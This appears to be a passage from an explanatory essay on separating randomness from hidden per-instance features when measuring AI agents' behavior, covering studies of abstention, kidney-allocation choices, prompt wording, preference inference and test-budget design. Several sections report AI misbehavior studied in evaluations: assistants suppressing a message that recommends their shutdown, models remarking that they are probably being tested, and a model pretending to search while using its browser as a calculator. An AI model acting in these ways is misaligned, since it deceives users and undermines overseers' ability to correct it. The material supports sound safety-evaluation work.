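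GPT-4o's switch point was about 77% confidence, and its policy temperature was 20 percentage points. With difficulty held constant, it would therefore abstain on about 73% of questions at 57% confidence and about 27% at 97% confidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as a soft, probabilistic transition.

Yet GPT-4o was not choosing at random in this experiment. The researchers ran each question once with greedy decoding, so apart from irregularities in the computing service, the slope must come from differences between questions. At 77% confidence, GPT-4o abstained on about half the questions and answered the other half, and some further feature decided which. Its policy temperature therefore measures how much the questions differ. (DeepSeek's model was an exception, because the researchers sampled its answers at a temperature of 0.7.)

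The recorded probabilities of abstaining on each question could show how random GPT-4o's choices would be with sampling. This would require the original probabilities, because the rescaling divided the log odds by 4.1. A rescaled split of 60 to 40 between two options was originally about 84 to 16.

### What a feature of each item does to the curve

Including a feature that differs between items, such as the difficulty of a question, can make a fitted curve steeper. For the maze agent with *a* = 3 within a maze and *b* = 4 between mazes, the pooled curve has a spread of 5. If a recorded feature, such as the initial direction of the route to the coin, accounts for three quarters of the variance in the thresholds, then mazes that share a value of this feature have thresholds with a standard deviation of only 2. The curve for these mazes has a spread of √(9 + 4) ≈ 3.6.

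The feature thus splits one gradual curve into several steeper ones, each centered at a different distance. If the recorded features explained all the differences between mazes, the spread would fall to 3, the agent's own randomness, but no further. The steepness of a fitted curve therefore gives only an upper limit on how random the agent is, because anything relevant that the experimenter leaves out makes the agent look more random.

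For GPT-4o, difficulty added little once the equation included confidence. But the researchers also showed each of four models its own answer and asked it to rate, in words, how likely the answer was to be right. These ratings predicted abstention in all four models, even after accounting for confidence. The transition therefore looked softer than it was partly because the first equation left out these ratings.

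Confidence also helps cause the choice. When the researchers shifted the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B from a pattern typical of low confidence to one typical of high confidence, its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7%.

In a last experiment, they told GPT-4o to abstain if its confidence was below a stated level, which they raised from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. Adding the model's confidence to an equation that contained only the stated level raised a standard measure of fit from 0.11 to 0.24. The policy temperature was still 31 points. They asked each question once at each level, so the data contain 1,000 separate sweeps, one per question. The published curves pool these sweeps, but plotting them one by one would show whether GPT-4o has a single switch point for each question.

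### Which patient gets the kidney?

Some models make the same choice almost every time they see a prompt, yet appear undecided when researchers pool several prompts. Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, asked nine models to choose which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. There were 14 pairs of patients, who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependents. Every model went through the whole list 60 times at a temperature of 1, and the researchers published the shares for each pair. From these shares we can calculate how much of the variation lies between pairs:

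| Model | Answers for Patient A | Pairs with the same choice in all 60 runs | Repeat agreement | Variance between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 13 of 14 | 99.7% | 99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40% | 11 of 14 | 95% | 90% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 7 of 14 | 90% | 80% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku gave inconsistent answers on seven pairs, the only seven in which the patients had different numbers of dependents. The model may have chosen at random each time, or its earlier answers may have influenced its later ones, since each run was one long conversation that included its previous choices. If it chose the patient with fewer dependents the first time, it might have kept applying that principle. This would be an episode-level mixture, with each conversation as an episode. The researchers could test for this by checking whether the answers to these seven pairs are correlated across the 60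 conversations.

They also ran a larger set of 28 comparisons without showing the models their earlier answers. Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro then decided every comparison deterministically. When the choice was between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same state of health, both models chose whichever patient the prompt called Patient A. If the labels had been shuffled, the models' choices would have been split between the two patients, which would have looked like indecision about whether age or drinking mattered more.

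Another of their results shows why it is worth checking that repeated prompts are identical. The researchers repeated the 14 pairs ten times each at temperatures of 0 and 2. In two of the pairs, six models chose one patient at temperatures 0 and 2 and the other at 1, in nearly all runs each time. The researchers attribute this to temperature, but temperature changes how sharply a model favors its most probable answer, so it is hard to see how it could reverse a nearly unanimous choice twice. The patients differed by one drink a day in one of these pairs and by one dependent in the other. The published numbers are what we would expect if the two pairs had swapped places in the list for the extra runs.

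### The wording of a prompt

Bin Tareaf measured how much models respond to changes in wording that leave a game's rules and the available information unchanged. These changes shifted behavior significantly in only 8 of 71 comparisons, whereas changes in what the prompt told the model did so in 56 of 111. But wording sometimes had a very large effect. In a game where two players choose whether to cooperate, listing the two actions in the opposite order reduced cooperation by 58 percentage points in Qwen3-14B and by 40 points in Llama 3.1.

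A feature can also mislead researchers when it never varies. In another of Bin Tareaf's games, 24 copies of a model had to agree on a name from a list of ten. Six models agreed so quickly that they seemed not to need negotiation. But every copy had seen the names in the same order. After Bin Tareaf shuffled the list separately for each copy, five of these models still agreed, but only after 75 to 129 interactions, up from 50 or fewer.

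*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much prompt wording adds to the uncertainty of a benchmark score. One test used 200 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with three models, four prompt wordings, three temperatures and eight repeats of each combination. Differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance of the average score, and wording accounted for 2.7%. Average accuracy ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across the wordings.

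Messing excluded a fifth wording that did not tell the models to answer with a letter, so that many responses broke off before giving one. Counting these responses as wrong would have raised the share due to wording from 2.7% to 70%. A figure like 2.7% therefore describes a particular set of wordings and is not a property of the models.

It also describes the average score and not a single run. If we leave out interactions and differences between models and temperatures, the variance of the average is

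V(questions)/*N* + V(wording)/*W* + V(repeats)/(*N* × *W* × *R*),

for *N* questions, *W* wordings and *R* repeats. In the MMLU test, the design divides the variance between wordings by 4 and the variance between repeats by 200 × 4 × 8 = 6,400. Repeats can thus contribute almost nothing to the uncertainty of the average even if a model often changes its answer to the same question. In Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, noise between repeats was large for individual items but made up less than 0.5% of the variance of the average.

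The formula also shows that more runs can't remove the effect of wording. For one of Mikaelson and colleagues' curves, all 550 runs used the same template, and only the rank changed. More runs would determine the switch point for that template more precisely, but another wording might shift it. If an experimenter instead picked a wording at random for each run and pooled the results, differences between wordings would flatten the curve, just as differences between mazes do.

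### Varying twelve features at once

An experimenter can also vary many features and estimate the effect of each. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) did this in *Propensity Inference* to explain unsanctioned behavior, in which a model acts against human intentions or rules on its own initiative. They built 11 scenarios and tested 23 models in them. In one scenario, an AI assistant that sorts a chief executive's messages can suppress one that recommends shutting the assistant down.

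For each run, the researchers independently drew a random value for each of twelve features. Six were strategic, meaning they affected whether unsanctioned behavior would serve the model's presumed goals. These included a conflict between the model's goal and that of the humans, a threat to replace the model, and the chance that someone would review its actions. The other six included instructions to avoid misbehavior, the amount of irrelevant text, and the date. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression in which each value multiplies the odds of unsanctioned behavior by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, and a rate of 33% to 50%.

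The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model not to misbehave, and telling it how independently to act. Whether the behavior would achieve anything had little effect, although some prompts conveyed this only subtly.

To compare the two groups of features, the researchers measured how much each improved the fit. If the strategic features alone improve it by *A*, the others alone by *B*, and all twelve by *C*, then the strategic share is

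(*A* − *B* + *C*) / (2*C*).

The strategic features' share is the average of what they add on their own, *A*, and what they add after the other features, *C* − *B*, divided by the total improvement. This share was between 30 and 70% for most models, so neither group of features dominated.

Varying the features independently makes it easier to separate their effects than changing one scenario by hand. Goal conflict and threat did not rise and fall together, unlike the two distances to the cheese in the maze studies, so the effect of one couldn't be mistaken for the effect of the other. The design also reduces selection bias. If researchers adjust a threatening scenario until a model misbehaves and then remove the threat, misbehavior will probably decline even if the threat had no effect, because they had selected a version that produced an unusual amount of misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues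 therefore tried out their adjustments on random combinations of features.

But the design provides little evidence of how consistently a model behaves in any one situation. The twelve features can combine in about 7.4 million ways in each scenario. The study's 628,653 runs average about 2,500 for each model in each scenario, so hardly any exact prompt occurred twice. The published results give the effect of each feature, not the outcomes for individual prompts.

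A fitted probability of 50% could therefore mean that the model behaves differently from run to run, or that features missing from the regression determine its behavior. The regression may even include the right features but omit the way they combine. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever there is either a goal conflict or a threat, but not both. If each is present half the time, neither has any effect on average. The regression would then assign every prompt a probability of 50%, although each prompt always produces the same outcome.

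In one scenario, a single feature did come close to determining the behavior. A user asked an assistant to send an urgent email opposing a purchase of computer chips. The Claude 4.5 models almost always sent it when there was no goal conflict. When there was a conflict, they often didn't send it because they first asked the user for clarification. The researchers point out that asking for clarification could be a sensible response to a tense situation and need not reflect a goal of the model's own.

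### Which readings remain possible?

The studies differ most in how often they repeated an exact prompt:

| Study | Runs of each exact prompt | Temperature | Results for each prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikaelson and colleagues | 50 | Not given with the set-up | Yes, at each rank |
| Bin Tareaf, fixed offers | About 20 | 0.7 | Yes, at each offer |
| Kumaran and colleagues | 1 | Greedy, except 0.7 for DeepSeek | No, grouped by confidence |
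| Dickerson and colleagues, 14 pairs | 60, with varying earlier answers | 1 | Yes, for each pair |
| Messing, MMLU | 8 at each temperature | Three settings | No, only shares of variance |
| Järviniemi and colleagues | Almost always 1 | Not given in the main text | No, effects of features |

The uncontrolled-features reading explains GPT-4o's gradual curve for abstaining and nearly all the variation in its kidney choices. It does not explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices in the points game, where identical prompts led to different choices. Claude 3.5 Haiku's split decisions about kidneys are an intermediate case because its prompts were identical except for the record of its own earlier answers.

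When a model does give different answers to identical prompts, these experiments can't show whether it chose at the final answer or earlier in its reasoning. The model trained to answer as Alice or Bob shows that a few early words can determine everything that follows. To test for this in Gemini 2.5 Pro, researchers would need access to its reasoning, so they could stop it at several points and sample new continuations from each.

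All three readings remain possible for unsanctioned behavior. The episodes are long enough for an early event to shape the rest. One candidate for such an event is the model's remark that it is probably being tested, which the Claude 4.5 models often made. Järviniemi and colleagues could narrow down the explanations by taking 300 of their prompts with fitted probabilities near one half and running each ten times, which would add less than half a percent to the number of runs they have already done. If most prompts gave ten identical outcomes, they should look for missing features and combinations of features. If most gave mixed outcomes, they could compare runs of the same prompt to see whether those in which the model mentions a test early on end differently from the others.

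## What does the answer change about the agent's goals and future behavior?

A sudden switch in an agent's choice curve does not show that one goal overrides the other, because an agent that weighs both goals can also produce one instead of a gradual slope. If it weighs them without any randomness, it switches at the point where they balance. For example, if a coin is worth a walk of 7.3 steps when the exit is six steps away, such an agent fetches every coin that is seven steps away and none that are eight steps away.

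If the agent cared only about coins, it would not switch, and its curve would stay at 100% unless it sometimes lost its way to distant coins. In that case, the curve could slope down gradually.

### What the location and the slope measure

Let *d* be the number of steps to the coin and *c* the cost of a step. Let *v* be the coin's extra value, which is the value of the coin minus the value of leaving by the exit, including the cost of the walk there. Going for the coin is then better than leaving by *v* − *cd*. With the temperature *t* as the noise, the earlier softmax formula, which set the cost of a step at 1, becomes

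P(coin) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*v* − *cd*)/*t*)).

The curve crosses one half where *v* − *cd* = 0, at a distance of *v*/*c*. Its slope is −(*c*/*t*) × P × (1 − P), which has size *c*/(4*t*) at the crossing. Five agents show how the three numbers combine:

| *v* | *c* | *t* | Switch (steps) | Slope at the switch (percentage points per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.3 | 1 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 17 |
| 14.6 | 2 | 3 | 7.3 | 17 |
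| 14.6 | 2 | 1.5 | 7.3 | 33 |
| 7.3 | 1 | 0.75 | 7.3 | 33 |
| 14.6 | 1 | 1.5 | 14.6 | 17 |

Multiplying *v*, *c* and *t* by the same number leaves the curve unchanged, so an agent that cares twice as much about coins and steps but is also twice as noisy behaves exactly as before. The location of the switch shows how many steps the coin is worth to the agent. The slope depends on both how much the agent cares about steps and how noisy it is, so a steeper curve can mean that the agent cares more about both coins and steps or that it chooses less randomly.

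Researchers who study animals report relative value and choice variability separately. *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* fits a logistic curve to choices between varying amounts of two juices. The curve's midpoint gives the relative value of the juices, which is the rate at which the animal trades one for the other, and a steeper curve means less variable choices. In *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, weak electrical stimulation of that brain region during the second of two offers made both animals' choices less consistent, flattening the curve, but hardly changed the relative value.

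The slope of a pooled curve also reflects differences between mazes. If each maze has its own fixed threshold, each also has its own rate of exchange, and the pooled midpoint may predict the agent's behavior poorly in any one maze.

An experimenter can also test for a rate of exchange by moving the exit. Moving it from six steps to ten raises *v* by 4*c*, so the switch should move from 7.3 steps to 11.3. Some of the bargaining models discussed earlier failed a similar test because their thresholds did not move with the payoffs.

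### Can noisy choices reveal a preference?

The midpoint gives the rate of exchange only if the noise is symmetric, as it is in softmax. In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain a result already known to specialists, that you can't tell from choice probabilities which option is better on average without making assumptions about the noise. In their models, each option has a fixed utility plus noise that averages zero, and the agent takes whichever comes out higher. Suppose the coin comes out one step worse than the exit in 60% of runs and three steps better in the other 40%. The agent usually leaves by the exit, although the coin is worth 0.6 steps more on average.

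Such lopsided noise can arise naturally. In one of their examples, a person chooses between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-twenty chance of 20. Her utility for a sum of money is that sum raised to a power α, which varies evenly between 0.4 and 1.4 from one choice to the next. She takes the sure payment whenever α is below 1, which happens 60% of the time. But the gamble's utility exceeds the sure payment's by as much as 2.31 and falls short of it by at most 0.83, so on average it is higher by about 0.05. An observer who assumed symmetric noise would conclude that she prefers the sure payment.

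Reading the action probabilities from a network does not solve this problem, because the result holds even for an observer who knows them exactly. Response times can help, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume that a choice takes less time the larger the difference in utility at that moment. Let *p* be the probability of choosing option *x* over *y*, and let F_x(τ) and F_y(τ) be the shares of *x* choices and *y* choices that take no longer than τ. If

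*p* × F_x(τ) ≥ (1 − *p*) × F_y(τ) for every τ,

then *x* has at least as high an average utility as *y*, whatever the shape of the noise. In other words, *x* must be ahead among the choices made within any time limit. In the gambling example, the gamble would be ahead among the fastest choices and the sure payment in the total. The test would give no verdict, but at least it would not give the wrong one.

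A maze network that does the same calculation at every step has no response time to measure. For a language model, researchers could count the tokens it writes before it answers, but they would first have to show that its reasoning gets shorter as its preference gets stronger.

If we do know the form of the noise, we can use it to learn how strongly the agent prefers one goal to another at each distance. Without noise, its choices show only which goal it ranks higher. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) considers an observer who knows the temperature of a softmax policy, how strongly the agent discounts later rewards, and how the environment responds to actions. This observer can work out the agent's rewards except for two kinds of change that never affect the policy. One adds a reward for entering a state and subtracts it when the agent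 leaves. The other moves reward between the possible results of an action without changing the action's expected reward. For the coin agent, we lack the temperature, and we can't get it from the choice curve.

Dropping all assumptions about rationality makes the problem worse. An agent that always leaves by the exit may want to leave and plan well, or it may want the coin and always do the opposite of what would help, or it may want nothing and follow a fixed rule. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that explanations like these can fit a policy equally well, even for an observer who knows the policy perfectly. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They argue that, in any reasonable programming language, the perverse planner takes about as long to describe as the sensible one, and the fixed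 rule is simpler than both. To infer what the agent wants, we need assumptions that we can't get from observation alone. Someone who only wants to predict its moves in the same mazes doesn't need these assumptions, because all the explanations predict the same moves.

### Fitting preferences and mistakes together

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) states its assumptions explicitly and tests how well they predict new choices. Three language models played three games in which their own payoff conflicted with a partner's payoff and the environment. In the public goods game, for example, each token a player contributes returns less than one token to that player but more than one to the two players together.

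The preference part of their model has weights for material payoffs, for inequality between the players and for the environment. A further parameter divides the material weight between the player and the partner. Five more parameters describe behavior:

- the precision, which corresponds to 1/*t* above
- how much the player discounts later rounds
- how often it plans only one step ahead
- its tendency to repeat its last move
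- how often it moves completely at random

Doubling all the weights and halving the precision would leave every choice probability unchanged, so Abels and colleagues require the sizes of the three weights to add up to 1. This makes the priorities comparable, but the weights then cannot show whether one language model has stronger priorities overall than another.

A player may depart from the best action because it misjudges the actions or because it chooses among them inconsistently. The precision parameter measures how closely choices follow the calculated values "without distinguishing between these possible sources of departure". Abels and colleagues add that fitting preferences and behavior together does not uniquely separate the two. For example, a player could contribute little because it cares little about its partner, plans short-sightedly or gives later rounds little weight.

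The joint model was still useful for prediction. In most conditions, a prompt told the language model what to care about. On new scenarios of the same game, the joint model predicted choices better than a calculation that assumed optimal play under the instructed priorities. It also did better than a version that kept those priorities and fitted only the behavioral parameters. Parameters from one game usually predicted the most likely choice in another game at least as accurately as the optimal-play calculation did.

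The estimated weights nevertheless depended on the setting. Models told to care only about the environment had an average environmental weight of 0.88 in the public goods game, 0.99 in a game about avoiding a collective loss and 0.42 in a game about sharing a limited resource. When models had no such instructions, their one-off choices between payoffs suggested that they valued the partner's payoff about as much as their own, but their choices in the games suggested almost no concern for it.

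For each game, Abels and colleagues ran 100 scenarios ten times each and another 400 once each. Their model has no parameter for a scenario in which a language model consistently departs from the calculated values. If the language model makes the same unexpected choice in all ten runs, the fit can only treat this as low precision or as one of the other general tendencies. Researchers could estimate how often this happens by comparing the agreement between first-round choices in the repeated scenarios with the agreement that the fitted probabilities imply. If the actual agreement is higher, some of the apparent noise is a fixed response to the scenario.

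### Two agents with the same 10% rate

If testers run an agent once in each of many instances and it pursues an unwanted goal in 10% of them, every instance may carry a 10% chance, or one instance in ten may always produce the unwanted goal while the others never do.

| | 10% chance in every instance | One instance in ten always |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of seeing the goal in 20 runs of one random instance | 88% | 10% |
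| Chance of seeing it in 20 random instances, run once each | 88% | 88% |
| Chance in the worst instance | 10% | 100% |
| Share of instances where it is more likely than not | 0% | 10% |

The 88% is 1 − 0.9²⁰. If the instance determines the goal, testers will never find the problem by repeating a safe instance.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make the same point about success rates, which can be identical for an agent that fails predictably on certain tasks and one that fails at random. They measure consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the probability of success on a task. This equals twice the repeat agreement minus one. It is 0.64 if the agent has a 10% chance of failing on every task, and 1 if the task instance fully determines whether it fails. With only five runs per task, the estimate in the first case would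 average 0.71.

The two agents need different remedies. If one instance in ten always fails, developers can look for what these instances have in common and then block them or change the training. Running the agent three times on each instance and taking the majority result would not help. If every run instead has an independent 10% chance of failing, taking the majority would reduce the failure rate to 2.8%, provided that a run has no lasting effects before someone compares the results.

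It also matters whether the agent chooses its goal at random once per episode or at every decision. Suppose an episode contains 20 decisions, and 10% of all decisions serve the unwanted goal. If the agent chooses afresh each time, 88% of episodes contain at least one such decision, but fewer than one in 100,000 contain ten or more. If it chooses once at the start, 90% of episodes contain none, and in the rest every decision serves the unwanted goal. A monitor that checks the first few decisions could stop those episodes early.

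### How to divide a testing budget

Suppose testers can afford *T* runs and divide them among *N* instances with *R* runs each. The chance that they never see the unwanted goal is

(E[(1 − p)^*R*])^*N*.

If each of *T* runs uses a different instance, the chance that none of them shows the problem is (1 − mean(p))^*T*, where p is the chance that a run on a given instance shows it. Running each instance *R* times within the same total can't lower that chance, because the average of (1 − p)^*R* is at least (1 − mean(p))^*R*. Testers should therefore run as many different instances as they can, once each.

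The same rule applies when they want to estimate the overall rate. With *W* for the variance within instances, E[p(1 − p)], and *B* for the variance between them, Var(p), the estimated rate has variance

(*B* + *W*/*R*)/*N* = (*RB* + *W*)/*T*,

which grows with *R* unless *B* is zero. If one instance in ten always fails, 200 runs give a standard error of 2.1 percentage points when they cover 200 instances, but 6.7 points when they cover 20 instances ten times each. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives the same rule of one response per prompt for a different measurement.

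But new instances are not always free. A program can generate mazes at almost no cost, while a realistic scenario for an AI assistant may take hours to write. If a new instance costs as much as *k* runs, the testers pay *N*(*k* + *R*) in total. For a fixed budget, the variance is then proportional to

(*B* + *W*/*R*)(*k* + *R*) = *Bk* + *W* + *BR* + *Wk*/*R*.

Only the last two terms depend on *R*. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

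*R* = √(*kW*/*B*).

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, apply this formula to programming tests. They gave 16 language models 99 problems under two prompts, with five runs each. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems. *W* was only about 0.28 times *B*, so repeats become worthwhile when adding a new problem takes more resources than about 3.5 runs. Unlimited repeats would have narrowed the median model's confidence interval by only 14%. Zhou and colleagues conclude that the main reason to repeat runs is to estimate *W* and *B*, and that two or three runs per problem are enough for this.

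Testers don't need to repeat every instance for this purpose. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes spending a budget of 1,100 runs on 880 coding tasks by running every task once and a random 220 of them a second time. If the two runs rarely disagree, the evaluator can justify a narrower confidence interval for the score on these tasks. In a trial with recorded results, the intervals were narrower on average than those from uniform random sampling for 15 of 16 model configurations, with a median reduction of 30.6%. For an agent with a 10% rate overall, 220 such repeats would produce about 40 disagreements if every instance carried the same risk, and none if each instance always led to the same outcome.

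Testers can distinguish these two cases even more efficiently by repeating the instances that failed. An instance enters this group with a probability proportional to p, so the share that fails again estimates E[p²]/mean(p). This share is 10% if every instance carries the same risk and 100% if the instance fully determines the outcome. If it is 40%, then E[p²] is 0.04, *B* is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03, and *W* is 0.1 − 0.04 = 0.06. If a new instance takes as many resources as eight runs, the best number of runs per instance is √(8 × 0.06/0.03) = 4. The testers have to leave these repeats out of their estimate of the overall failure rate, since they would make it too high.

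### When only the overall rate matters

These differences matter little for estimating how often an agent will misbehave in a fixed setting. If future instances come from the same source as the tested ones, the expected rate is mean(p) in every case.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers predicted how often a new model would misbehave without needing to know whether a given conversation would always produce the misbehavior or only sometimes. They took conversations with an earlier model, had the new model write the next response, and counted how often it misbehaved. For 60 combinations of model release and type of misbehavior, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

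*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to kinds of failure that testers have not yet seen. In the basic version of the method, each round draws a new input, runs the system once, and updates an upper limit on the probability that the next run will show a new kind of failure. Testers can check this limit after every round and stop when it is low enough, without invalidating the statistical guarantee. Because each round varies both the input and the system's random choices, the method doesn't need to separate their effects.

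The argument fails when the setting changes. Suppose one tested instance in ten always produces the unwanted goal, and such instances make up half of those from a new group of users. The rate rises from 10% to 50%, whereas an agent with the same 10% risk in every instance would stay at 10%. The setting can easily change unnoticed. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while pretending to search, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of this error, their largest, to differences between the test environment and the real one rather than to changes in the conversations.

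Even in a fixed setting, the average is little help in predicting results for a user who keeps sending the same request. A company that sends an agent the same request 1,000 times a day would see about 100 failures a day if each run carried a 10% risk, but either none or 1,000 if the request itself determined the outcome.

The average is also a poor guide to rare but severe failures. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophe that happens once in ten million. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead estimate the probability of a harmful output for each query and extrapolate from the highest values to a larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. They also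 found that the total risk can be high even if no single query is especially dangerous. For example, if each of 5,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful output, the chance of at least one harmful output is 99.3%. They assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, which may not hold if users adapt their queries to the model's answers.
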